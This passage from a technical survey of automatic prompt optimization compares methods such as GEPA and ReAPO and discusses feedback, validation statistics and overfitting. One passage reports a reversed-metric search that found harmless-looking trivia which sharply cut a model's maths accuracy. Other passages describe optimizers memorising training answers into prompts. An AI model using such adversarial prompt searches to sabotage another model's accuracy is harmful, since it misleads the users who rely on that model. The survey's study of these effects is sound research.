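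The PUPA prompts show how the rules build up. The original prompt contained only an instruction to write a privacy-preserving request to an outside model, and it scored 82.3 during the search. An early revision added instructions to replace names, dates, places and links with general terms, and scored 91.0. Two later versions in the same search, with added rules such as describing a made-up character as fictional, scored 94.4 and 94.7. Most of the gain came early, but the prompt kept getting longer.

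The later PUPA prompts also contain a course code, a person's name and the name of an internal system, as examples of what to remove. These seem to come from users' queries in the training data. If so, a prompt meant to protect privacy contains private details. In PUPA only the trusted model reads that prompt, but a team should check an optimized prompt for private details before sharing it.

GEPA can also find wording that lowers a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the metric on AIME problems so that wrong answers raised the score. GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the prompt, none of which contradicted the task, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses now ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" from the formatting instruction instead of its actual answer. The search had found a quirk in how the model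 responds to instructions, and a search for higher scores can presumably find quirks too.

### Scores, error messages and explanations

For the post about lunch at Rosie's, the evaluator could return any of these:

- **A bare score:** "This trajectory got a score of 0.5."
- **A score with an error message:** "0.5. Failed check: every item is well known."
- **A written explanation:** "0.5. Rosie's is a local café and Mum is a private person. Only Dune is well known, so one item was enough."

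Unlike the score alone, the error message identifies which requirement failed. Only the explanation shows how the team applies that requirement, for example that a café doesn't count.

In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) optimized a prompt for analysing facility support requests, once with only the total score as feedback and once with a separate score for each aspect of the output. With the separate scores, the optimizer reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 rollouts, compared with about 600 with the total alone. The final test scores were 86.3 with separate scores and 82.5 with the total. The feedback was only a set of numbers, so an evaluator doesn't have to write prose to be useful, and it may be enough to report which requirement failed.

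Detailed error messages made a larger difference when the model had to write code. In another of their tests, the optimizer improved a prompt for generating CUDA kernels (small programs for graphics processors), using feedback that included compiler errors with line numbers, failed tests and relevant documentation. When they optimized each problem separately, 32.3% of the kernels ran at least 10% faster than the standard version, compared with 12.9% when the optimizer saw only scores. Few evaluators of ordinary text can locate a fault as exactly as a compiler, which often identifies the line.

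Adding written feedback to scores does not always help. *MoMHa* (2026), whose optimizer revises the whole program around a model, compared three kinds of feedback on an artificial text classification task. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with the full record of each run. According to the paper, the summary probably did worse because it hid which of several model calls had caused the failure. A summary can include only the clues that its writer noticed. However, the comparison covers one task and uses the best result of each search, so the drop from 41.0% to 34.9% may be partly luck.

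The finished prompt also needs enough detail to tell the model how to avoid common mistakes. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) presents a method that sorts failures into categories and writes guidance on avoiding each one. When the prompt included only the category descriptions and a general warning to watch out for them, performance fell on both datasets.

Successful runs can help too. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) ran each task several times with the same instructions and, where the results differed, showed the reflecting model a success beside a failure. On a task that asks a model to rank responses, this raised GPT-5.4 Nano's accuracy from 67.2% with the original instructions to 77.8%. Showing the reflecting model one failed run at a time lowered accuracy to 62.7%. In the team's example, an output that correctly leaves out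 a café would keep the model from concluding that it should leave out every restaurant.

The value of feedback also depends on the optimizing model's existing knowledge. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simplicity is Enough* that GPT-5 lost at most 3.4 points on public benchmarks when they withheld some or all details of its failures, but lost 35 points on a company's meeting-scheduling task when they gave it only total scores.

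Good feedback alone is not enough, however. In their GPT-4.1 Mini experiments, Agrawal and colleagues gave TextGrad the same metric and feedback functions as GEPA, except for the comments on individual modules, which TextGrad could not use. TextGrad gained 6.1 points, while GEPA gained 12.2. Some of the difference probably comes from how the two optimizers choose which prompt to revise next.

### Testing the gradient metaphor

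If written criticism works like a gradient, false criticism should push the prompt in the wrong direction. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), arithmetic with made-up operators, and puzzles about who is telling the truth (Web of Lies). They began with a plain instruction such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and revised it ten times, using three training questions each time. Then they removed or falsified parts of the procedure.

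The table shows the results when each new prompt replaced the old one without a validation test. Melcer and colleagues ran every variant 30 times this way.

| Variant | What the revising model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Question, output and right answer, with a single request for a new prompt | Worse than the three gradient requests on Web of Lies, no significant difference on the others |
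| Incorrect evaluation | A wrong answer presented as the right one | No significant loss on any dataset |
| No evaluation | Question and output, without any reference answer | Significant loss on Web of Lies only |
| Improve | The prompt alone, with a request to make it better | Better than the original prompt on science and arithmetic |
| Rewrite | The prompt alone, with a request to rephrase it | No significant gain |

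The second row is the strongest evidence against the metaphor. Training a neural network's weights on wrong answers would teach the network those answers. Melcer and colleagues looked for this effect too, and continued the revisions for 100 steps. The model did not learn the false answers, even on the science questions, where the "right" answer was always the option after the correct one, a rule that a prompt could have stated in one sentence. Accuracy on the 30 real training questions also stopped climbing, whereas it would have kept climbing if the optimizer were gradually fitting them.

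Their explanation is that the revisions mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step, to keep the answer within the length limit, or not to give up too early. A model can write that advice after seeing the questions and a few attempts, whether or not the reference answers are correct. In the "improve" variant, it can sometimes do so without seeing any questions. But real feedback helped on two of the three datasets, Web of Lies and arithmetic, where the full procedure beat "improve".

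One of the best prompts improved accuracy through a false rule. In this run, a second model criticised the solver's answers, and the optimizer revised that critic's prompt as well. The correct answer in Web of Lies is occasionally "unknown". In one puzzle, the solver answered "unknown" for all three characters, and the critic replied that all three told the truth, although the status of one could not be determined. In its next reflection, the optimizer concluded that these puzzles always have definite answers. The new prompt therefore told the solver never to accept "unknown" prematurely, and to treat the temptation to do so as a sign that it should reason further. Accuracy rose because the solver had been answering "unknown" far too often and was usually wrong when it did. Optimizers that saw the true answers wrote a milder and more accurate rule, which the solver often ignored.

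The finding of "no significant loss" doesn't rule out a loss that 30 runs were too few to detect. Each comparison had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Melcer and colleagues ran only five trials of each version with a validation test, where the chance was 12%. They used one model and three tasks with objective answers, where a capable model can guess most of the useful advice. The extraction team's definition of "well known" is a judgment call. A false comment about the café could easily put a wrong rule into the prompt.

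Vassilyev and colleagues still defend the analogy, but call it "functional, not formal". They accept that a written diagnosis can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways that a real gradient cannot. But they argue that prompt optimization shares some problems with ordinary training, such as overreacting to one odd case or undoing an earlier improvement, and that similar remedies help. For example, they gave the revising model a running record of past changes and the reasons for them, much as some training methods carry over part of the previous step. This beat the basic loop in five of eight combinations of task and model.

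That claim is weaker than the one Melcer and colleagues tested, and both can be right. Keeping a record of changes is sensible whether or not criticism behaves like a derivative. GEPA doesn't depend on the metaphor either, since it generates a new prompt in one step and tests the result. In practice, the metaphor can misleadingly make an edit sound calculated from the failures, when it is a model's guess about their cause.

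### Use in 2026

The GEPA project lists many users in its *Showcase*. According to that list, Google has built GEPA into its Agent Development Kit, where developers run it with "adk optimize". Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform also uses it to rewrite an agent's main instructions and check them against the customer's test suite. Databricks uses it in Genie, an agent that answers questions about company data, to balance accuracy against cost when searching for the right tables. OpenAI's Cookbook has a guide that combines GEPA with human review and LLM judges. Dropbox, Nubank and Microsoft have used it to optimize the prompts of LLM judges.

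Some teams use GEPA to optimize instructions for coding agents. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues optimized written guidelines for working on Bleve, an open-source search library. With the guidelines, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 98.3% of the tasks, up from 79.3%. The same guidelines, without further optimization, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate from 94.8% to 100%.

The *Showcase* collects success stories, so it can't show how often GEPA fails. Some evidence comes from Vassilyev and colleagues, who ran GEPA as a baseline on two newer models, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reflecting model. It improved on the original instructions in five of eight comparisons and did worse in the other three, all on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. On AppWorld's standard test, GPT-5.4 Nano's score fell from 81.5% to 76.2%. GEPA keeps the original prompt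 in its pool, so the prompt it returned must have done at least as well as the original on the 56 validation tasks, but it did worse on the 168 new ones.

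## Choosing among candidate prompts

What happened to GEPA on AppWorld can happen with any optimizer, because an optimizer has to choose prompts by their scores on a limited number of cases, and those scores are partly luck.

A careful team tests in stages. It first compares each edited prompt with its parent on a few cases (three, in GEPA) and discards edits that plainly fail. It then chooses among the remaining prompts by their scores on the validation set. Finally, it runs the chosen prompt and the original once each on the held-out cases to measure the improvement.

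Validation usually takes the most rollouts, since testing 30 candidates on 200 cases already requires 6,000. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes a way to reduce this number. The optimizer first writes all its candidates and then validates only some of them. It picks these at random or with a small model that predicts each prompt's score and favors unfamiliar wording.

Validation seems to help more by finding good prompts than by blocking bad ones. Melcer and colleagues tested this on the truth-telling puzzles in Web of Lies. When the optimizer wrote five versions at each step and kept the one that scored best on validation, accuracy was significantly higher than when each new prompt always replaced the old one. When it wrote one version and used validation only to accept or reject it, they found no significant gain. But comparing more versions also makes it more likely that the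 winner scored highest by luck.

### Any improvement, a tie or a margin

Suppose the validation set has 50 cases, and the old and new prompts get different verdicts on about seven of them (14%). Only those cases can show which prompt is better. The table gives the approximate chance of accepting an edit under three rules, calculated from these assumptions.

| True effect of the edit | Accept any improvement | Accept ties too | Require a lead of three cases |
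|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points worse | 29% | 43% | 9% |
| No effect | 42% | 58% | 17% |
| 2 points better | 57% | 71% | 28% |
| 10 points better | 97% | 99% | 84% |

All three rules usually accept edits that bring a large improvement. For small effects, accepting any improvement is not much better than chance. Accepting ties lets in more than half of the useless edits, although it also keeps harmless changes that a later edit might build on. Requiring a margin rejects most bad edits, but it also rejects about seven in ten edits that would add two points.

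The best rule depends on how many of the proposed edits improve the prompt. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: classifying questions, sorting messages from bank customers, and solving school maths problems. They scored every proposed prompt on 600 extra cases. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the prompt they would replace.

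When most edits are harmful, a small lead is more likely to be luck. Hu and Tang give a formula for the lead that an edit needs before accepting it is a good bet:

required lead = −μ e² / s²

Here μ is the average true effect of a proposed edit, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and e is the standard error of the measured lead. In the example with 50 cases, e is about 5.3 points. If the average edit lowers the score by 5 points and s is also 5, an edit needs a lead of 5.6 points, or about three cases. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that each comparison uses fresh cases.

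*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) sets the margin with a betting game instead. The program starts with one unit of money. It multiplies the money by 1.5 for each case that only the new prompt passes, halves it for each case that only the old one passes, and ignores the rest. It accepts the edit if the money reaches 20, which takes at least eight cases that only the new prompt passes. An edit that is no better than the old prompt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the program checks the total. That limit applies to each edit separately, so about five of 100 useless edits could still be accepted.

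To test PACE, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction into a maths prompt, so that removing it was known to help. With 40 validation cases, a simpler rule that accepted any improvement in score accepted about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% didn't help. PACE accepted only the edit that removed the instruction. In a harder version, where removing the instruction raised the score by about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and the simpler rule gained 18. PACE's advantage was clearest where no real improvement was available. The simpler rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run there, and one small model lost 4.9 points.

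Hu and Tang compared rules for accepting a revised prompt over complete runs, following a design they had fixed in writing beforehand. Each run used the same validation cases in every round. With 16 cases, none of the stricter rules reliably improved on accepting any gain. Requiring a standard significance test did much worse than accepting any gain on question classification, where the final prompts gained 7.4 points less for one model and 12.3 less for the other. Choosing a winner on half of the cases and confirming it on the other half did 1.6 points worse on average, which was within the noise.

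They suggest a reason why the simple rule held up. A prompt that won partly by luck has a score that is too high, and every later prompt has to beat that score on the same cases, so the inflated score acts as a hidden margin. Their experiments fit this explanation but do not isolate it. With a small validation set, then, a strict rule can easily do more harm than good.

### How much of the best score is luck

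If a prompt with a true pass rate of 70% is tested on 50 cases, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 points. If an optimizer tests 20 prompts with that same true rate, each on its own random 50 cases, the highest score will average about 82%, because the highest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 prompts, the multiplier is 2.51 and the highest score will average about 86%.

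On 50 fresh cases, the winner should score about 70%, because its luck does not carry over. A single result of 65% or 75% would not be surprising. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this bias arises even though no model is being trained. Comparing several prompts on the same labelled data and reporting the best score is enough to cause it.

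Optimizers normally score all candidates on the same cases, which reduces how much luck inflates the winner's score. If the set has many easy cases, every prompt's score rises and none gains an advantage. Only the cases on which the prompts disagree can separate them. Two prompts with unrelated failures that each pass 70% of cases would disagree on 42% of them. If the candidates disagree on only 14%, the spread in their scores due to luck shrinks by a factor of √3, so the best of 20 scores about 77% instead of 82%, and the best of 100 about 79%. An easy set still raises all the scores, so the team should report the gain over the original prompt on the same cases instead of the winner's score alone.

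In practice some candidates really are better. Suppose the true rates of the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points around 70%, and the luck that separates them has a standard deviation of 3.7. The winner will then show about 79%, a lead of 9 points over the average candidate. With s for the spread of true rates and e for the luck, Hu and Tang's model gives

part of the lead due to luck = lead × e² / (s² + e²)

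which is about 5.5 points. The winner's true rate is therefore around 73.5%. Choosing the top scorer was worthwhile, but it gained less than half of what the scores suggest.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in GEPA, using Qwen3.5-4B for the tasks and a budget of 1,000 scored outputs. With 16 validation cases, the reported gain on question classification was 38.8 points, but the gain on 600 held-out cases was 19.2. For the bank messages, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. On the maths problems, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the new prompt was 0.9 points worse than the original on held-out cases. With 256 validation cases, the reported and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

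A larger validation set did not lead GEPA to better prompts. After 2,250 scored outputs on question classification, its real gains were 18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 points with 16, 64 and 256 validation cases. Within that budget, GEPA built a pool of 91 prompts when it used 16 cases and nine when it used 256, and the wider search seems to have made up for the noisier choice. MIPROv2, which draws on much the same pool of instructions whatever the size of the validation set, gained more with 256 cases (11.4 points) than with 16 (5.8).

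A team with few labelled cases may therefore want to validate on a small set, as long as it does not trust the score. Hu and Tang recommend running the original prompt and the current one on 64 cases that the optimizer has never used for selection. In their loops with 16 cases, the reported gain was then no longer too high on average, and it was typically off by 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 without the extra cases. Many real gains are no bigger than 5.7 points, so a team would need a few hundred cases to confirm an improvement of a few points.

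Smaller comparisons also show that validation scores can be a poor guide to performance on new cases. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 optimized prompts, which gained 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases. Of the 12 that improved on validation, three lost accuracy on the test. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each passed 16 of 24 development cases but differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out cases.

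### Looking at the held-out set every round

If the extraction team checks its held-out posts after every round and goes back to the previous prompt whenever the result is worse, those posts become a second validation set. The final score on them then tends to be too high, because the team chose the prompt partly for results that were due to chance.

Hu and Tang's loops reused one selection set in every round, and the current prompt's score on that set quickly became inflated. After 11 to 20 rounds, the inflation averaged 13.6 points with 16 cases in the set, 7.2 points with 64, and 1.7 points with 256.

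Even a single retrospective comparison of prompts can mislead if the same data is used to pick the best prompt and to measure its advantage. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) scored the 152 prompts that an optimizer had tried in 12 runs on the test data. The best prompt in each run seemed to beat the one the optimizer returned by 0.021 on average, which suggested that the optimizer had discarded better prompts. When the paper instead picked the best prompt on half of the test data and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the difference over many random splits was −0.001.

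*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a safer way to reuse a held-out set. A program controls access to the set and compares a candidate's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it confirms only that the training score holds up. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The team learns when it has overfitted but gets too little detail to start fitting the held-out cases.

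Their second method, SparseValidate, can give yes/no answers, such as whether accuracy is above 75%. Ten such answers have at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so they can lead to at most 1,024 different sequences of later prompts, far fewer than exact scores allow. If the chance of a misleading result in each sequence is small enough, the chance of one in any of them is small too.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied a similar idea to machine learning competitions, where people submit repeatedly to the same leaderboard. Their program releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root.

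These guarantees need far more cases than most prompt developers have. The Ladder's error is at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of cases. Ignoring the constant, the bound for 20 prompts is about 52 percentage points with 50 cases, which guarantees almost nothing, and about 11 points with 10,000 cases. The worst case is also rare. When Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions from a real competition, even the ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting. A team with 50 held-out posts can still apply the idea by checking scores on them rarely and ignoring small differences, but it should collect new posts for the final test.

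Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, reuse a limited set of cases by splitting it repeatedly. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of prompts, uses half of the cases to weight the prompts by score, measures them on the other half, and averages the result over ten random splits. They tested it on maths and law questions with eleven open models. Reporting the best prompt's score, as is usual, gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, which was enough to reverse some conclusions about whether tuning had helped.

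Luck explains only part of that gap. The reference value uses SIREN's weights, which are nearly equal. If one prompt scores 60% and another 50%, the weights are about 52.5% and 47.5%, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. A simpler method picks the winner on half of the data and scores it on the other half. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below those reported the usual way, and that difference is probably a better estimate of the luck.

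### ReAPO: one agent and one line of prompts

ReAPO, which Dumitrescu and colleagues introduced in November 2026, uses a single agent to revise the prompt, without a validation set or GEPA's pool of candidates. In each round, the agent runs the system on all the training cases, reads what happened in up to 15 of the worst, sorts the failures by cause and edits the prompt. The agent keeps the edit if the new training score is at least as high as the best so far. If the score is lower, it reverts unless the drop is small and looks like noise. After five rounds (six on IFBench), ReAPO returns the prompt with the highest training score.

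They tested it on the six tasks from the GEPA experiments, with GPT-4.1 Mini running the optimized systems. Each score in the table is a percentage averaged over five runs, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. The column headings show which model wrote the edits.

| Task | Original prompts | ReAPO, GPT-4.1 Mini | ReAPO, GPT-5 | Rollouts, ReAPO | Rollouts, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
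| HotpotQA | 39.3 | 68.5 (67.9–69.3) | 68.2 (66.9–69.3) | 900 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 43.9 | 54.3 (52.3–55.6) | 59.1 (57.9–60.3) | 900 | 7,051 |
| AIME-2025 | 46.7 | 50.7 (48.7–52.7) | 54.0 (51.3–56.7) | 270 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 59.0 | 61.6 (59.8–63.5) | 61.8 (60.1–63.4) | 726 | 1,839 |
| IFBench | 48.4 | 50.8 (50.1–51.4) | 52.0 (50.8–53.3) | 1,050 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.5 | 91.4 (90.3–92.4) | 93.1 (92.7–93.5) | 666 | 2,426 |

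When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the edits, ReAPO had the highest average on HoVer, AIME and LiveBench-Math, ahead of GEPA and MIPROv2. But its intervals overlapped with GEPA's on most tasks, so the two performed about equally. GEPA was clearly better on PUPA, where it scored 93.0%, or 95.3% with merging. When GPT-5 wrote the edits instead, ReAPO clearly beat GEPA on HoVer, AIME and PUPA.

The larger difference is in rollouts and cost. GEPA used 2.5 to 7.8 times as many rollouts as ReAPO, and MIPROv2 had the same budget as GEPA. Much of ReAPO's reduction must come from skipping validation, which accounts for most of GEPA's rollouts. The six optimizations with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $17.40 in total for ReAPO and $64.50 for GEPA.

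Dumitrescu and colleagues warn that a single run can give the wrong idea of which method is better. On IFBench, Agrawal and colleagues had reported 52.7% for GEPA with GPT-4.1 Mini. When Dumitrescu and colleagues ran the same released prompts five times, the average was 50.8%, with an interval of 49.7% to 52.2%, and ReAPO's average was also 50.8%. Anyone who had compared the two using GEPA's published figure would have given it a lead of about two points. (A change in the hosted model could also explain part of the drop.)

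Their intervals also leave out how much the results would vary if the optimizer searched again and found a different prompt. For GEPA and MIPROv2, the five runs all test the same finished prompt, and the same seems to be true for ReAPO, so the intervals show only how much a single prompt's score varies between tests.

The study also covers five business tasks from UiPath, which employs the researchers and sells agents. GPT-5 wrote the edits and ran the agents, and the two optimizers had roughly equal budgets. On scheduling meetings, ReAPO scored 85.9%, GEPA 70.0% and the original prompt 44.0%. On questions about products, ReAPO scored 92.6% and GEPA 73.3%, below the original's 83.7%. ReAPO also led by 4.1 points on database queries. Neither optimizer improved the agent that routes customer requests. GEPA scored higher on insurance claims, with 90.3% against ReAPO's 80.2%.

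The claims result shows the risk of following one line of prompts. In an early round, the agent added an instruction to return the answer as plain text, but the system counted only answers submitted through a special tool. The training score still rose, so ReAPO kept the edit and every later prompt inherited it. GEPA could go back to a different candidate. When the researchers made the system require a final answer through the tool, ReAPO's score rose to 94.4%, compared with 89.6% for GEPA. The same change raised GEPA's product score to 85.2%, so most of its earlier deficit also came from answers that weren't submitted through the tool.

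Selecting on the training cases goes against the usual advice, since the edits came from failures on those same cases. Dumitrescu and colleagues reason that a company with few labelled examples would have to split them into two sets, leaving too few to choose reliably and fewer to learn from. They also tell the agent not to copy answers into the prompt, and they saw no systematic overfitting in the test results. But in at least one case, with GPT-4.1 Mini running the request-routing agent, ReAPO's prompt improved the training score while the test score fell from 79.8% to 76.3%. A final test on unseen cases would have revealed this drop, even without a validation set.

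### Memorised answers and new models

An optimizer can also write the answers to its training cases into the prompt. Lumer, Sen and colleagues found this in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), when they used GEPA on an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They had 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, with no topic in more than one group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks and by 0.079 on the test tasks. Nearly half of the winning prompt was training questions with their answers and sources.

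Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap between 0.202 and 0.079 came from choosing among noisy scores on 24 tasks. The memorised answers could hardly have raised the validation score, because the validation tasks covered different topics. Those answers didn't help on the training questions either, where the prompt gained only 0.090. In two further searches from different random starts, the test gains were 0.130 and 0.112, while the gap varied between 0.034 and 0.160, as one would expect if luck caused it.

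The memorised text mostly made the prompt longer. Without it, the prompt scored 0.036 lower on 100 test tasks, a difference within the noise. The useful part was a set of general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it.

Held-out cases from the same source can miss a different kind of overfitting. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that keep their gains on such cases but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks. These prompts have often accumulated many narrow rules. If all the extraction team's posts come from one month, a rule about that month's celebrities could pass every test but fail on the next month's posts. The held-out set should therefore include some later posts.

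Choosing the prompt with the best validation accuracy may not improve test results over a plain prompt. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, prompts chosen this way averaged 74.0% to 74.3% over six test sets, depending on how many examples the optimizer had, while the plain prompts averaged 74.5%.

Gains from optimized prompts often carry over to another model, but the ranking of the prompts may change. Dumitrescu and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA and ReAPO had optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini and ran them on Qwen3.5-9B. On HoVer, the original prompts scored 36.9%, GEPA's 49.9% and ReAPO's 53.5%. On AIME, ReAPO's prompt scored 65.0%, little better than the original's 63.0%, while a prompt optimized on Qwen3.5-9B itself scored 72.0%.

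On PUPA, GEPA's prompt did better than ReAPO's on GPT-4.1 Mini, but on Qwen3.5-9B it scored 90.5% and ReAPO's scored 95.9%. ReAPO's prompt contained a strict privacy rule that GPT-4.1 Mini often broke and Qwen3.5-9B followed more closely. A team that switches models should score its saved candidates again, since the best prompt for the old model may not be the best for the new one.

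## Using human grades to edit the prompt

The optimizers described so far needed a scoring function that they could call hundreds or thousands of times. Many teams don't have one, but they have people who can judge whether an output is good. How much a person's grade helps depends on its form. Suppose a reviewer grades the output for the post about lunch at Rosie's, where the model listed Rosie's, Mum and Dune.

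| Grade | What it lacks | What an optimizer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | The fault, and how bad it is | Count it in a pass rate, or let a model guess the fault |
| "The other list is better" | Whether either list is good enough | Rank the two prompts behind the lists |
| 2 out of 5 | The fault, and what this reviewer means by a 2 | Average the scores and detect partial improvements |
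| "Nobody knows Rosie's or your mum" | How much this fault matters compared with others | Write a new instruction |

A reviewer who rates an output favorably may still want something changed. In an example from *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a guide by OpenAI and the consultancy Bain, a reviewer rates an output "good" but adds that it shouldn't include headers. The rating alone would not lead an optimizer to remove them.

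In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) measured how much a written explanation adds to a choice between two candidates, since the choice alone carries at most one bit of information. Their optimizer repeatedly asks a model to improve the best candidate so far, and an evaluator compares the new candidate with the previous best and explains its choice. When the task was to design molecules that bind to six proteins, the average score was 9.91 with the explanations and 8.17 with the choices alone. Sampling many molecules without any feedback scored 8.13, so the choices alone helped very little. When the explanations were shuffled between molecules, the score fell to 7.81. The feedback came from chemistry software and included measured properties and similar known compounds, so a reviewer's short comment would probably add less.

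### Turning comments into principles

A comment about one output has to become a general rule before it can go into the prompt. Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023), in *ConstitutionMaker*, built a tool that does this while a person chats with a bot:

1. The bot writes three candidate replies.
2. The person praises, criticises or rewrites one of them. For praise and criticism, a model suggests three reasons, and the person picks one or writes their own.
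3. Another model call turns the reason into a rule, which the tool calls a principle. When a travel bot produced a week's itinerary for Japan straight away, one person complained that it ignored the user's interests. The resulting principle told the bot to ask about interests before proposing an itinerary.
4. The tool adds the principle to the prompt. The person can edit it, rewind the conversation and check whether the new replies follow it.

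After a rewrite, the model first describes how the two versions differ and then writes a principle from the difference.

Fourteen technology workers spent 20 minutes with this tool and 20 minutes with a simpler one, which showed a single reply and left them to write the principles themselves. Twelve preferred the full tool. Participants wrote an average of 6.8 principles per chatbot with the full tool and 4.4 with the simpler one. Praise led to 40 of the 95 principles and criticism to 28. People nearly always accepted a suggested reason when they praised a reply (37 of 40 times), but usually wrote their own when they criticised one (20 of 28). A model's guesses may therefore be a poor substitute for a reviewer's actual complaints.

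The study measured how well participants thought the tool worked, but nobody independently graded the finished chatbots. Some principles made sense for the reply that led to them but backfired because the prompt applied them to every reply. One participant praised the travel bot for asking about budget, and the resulting principle made it ask only about budget. Another participant, wanting more hotels, asked for at least ten recommendations and later asked for exactly one, and the bot alternated between the two.

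In Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, a question-answering agent instead stores experts' comments and retrieves only those relevant to a new question. If an expert points out that an answer must work in PostgreSQL, a type of database, the agent applies the comment to later database questions but not to one about drawing charts. With 32 comments, the share of answers to new questions that met the experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%. An LLM judge scored the answers against a list of these expectations, and Databricks wrote the comments from the same list. The result shows that the agent can apply a comment to new cases, but reviewers who are less consistent than a written list may see a smaller improvement.

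### Learning from choices between outputs

People often find it easier to choose between two outputs than to give a score or explain a fault. But 20 candidate prompts make 190 pairs, and comparing every pair on ten inputs would take 1,900 choices. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, designed an algorithm that decides which pairs are worth showing:

1. The user supplies a few examples of the task or a first prompt, and a model writes a pool of candidate prompts from them.
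2. A small neural network predicts a hidden quality score u for each prompt, using the choices made so far.
3. The program selects the prompt with the highest predicted score. As its opponent, it selects one that also has a high predicted score or differs enough from earlier prompts that the prediction is uncertain.
4. The user sees an output from each prompt and picks the better one. The program retrains the network and returns to step 3.
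5. At the end, the program returns the prompt with the highest predicted score among those it has shown.

The network can infer scores from choices because the algorithm assumes that a larger difference in quality makes the choice more predictable:

P(user prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_a − u_b))

If two prompts are equally good, each wins half the time.

Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 tasks, where it found better prompts than random search and two other methods of choosing pairs. One task was to name the larger of two animals. The best instruction at the start was to choose the second animal, which was right 30% of the time. After 60 choices, the algorithm's top instruction was an odd rule about fish that scored 55%, and after 120 it had found the correct instruction, which scored 100%.

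The experiment simulated those choices, with no human input, by putting each prompt's accuracy into the formula. As a result, a prompt with 100% accuracy beat one with 30% only about 67% of the time. A real user would probably choose more reliably when one answer is plainly wrong, but would see just one output from each prompt, whereas the simulated choices depended on accuracy over a whole validation set.

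The algorithm also can't add new prompts to its pool. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, add them by rewriting the current leading prompt, and an LLM judge makes the choices. Their optimizer pairs a prompt that seems likely to beat most others with an opponent it might still lose to. Among methods that don't use reference answers, it had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks.

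*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) makes more use of each comparison. A judge sees outputs from two prompts, but not the prompts, then picks one and explains why. A second model uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new prompt is added to the pool. After 15 comparisons on each of nine reasoning tasks, the selected prompts averaged 87.5%, about the same as GEPA's 87.0%. Without reference answers for the training questions, the average was 83.9%. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, adding more questions without answers didn't help, probably because the judge couldn't tell which outputs were right.

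An expert who knows the answers could fill that gap, and could make 15 comparisons by hand if each involves only a few outputs. But none of these experiments tested this. The evidence that choices can improve prompts comes from simulated users and model judges.

### Using a reviewer's explanation as feedback text

Reflective optimizers such as GEPA accept any text as feedback, so a reviewer's explanation can go straight to the model that rewrites the prompt. But a comment such as "Mum isn't well known" applies to one output from the old prompt. The new prompt produces a different output, which someone also has to grade. At a minute per rollout, a person would need about 66 hours per task to grade every rollout in GEPA's six-task experiments.

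A correction that applies to the input stays valid whatever the next prompt produces. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), GEPA's feedback includes the incorrect sentence in the note and its corrected version. The reflecting model can use these to work out what medical knowledge was missing, for example that a drug doesn't suit the symptoms.

People can also write rules for giving feedback instead of commenting on each output. *PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)* (2024) used feedback templates written by people, which raised scores on four tasks compared with the same method without the templates. The templates cover only the kinds of mistakes their writers expected, so someone still has to read some outputs to find the others.

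### The OpenAI workflow

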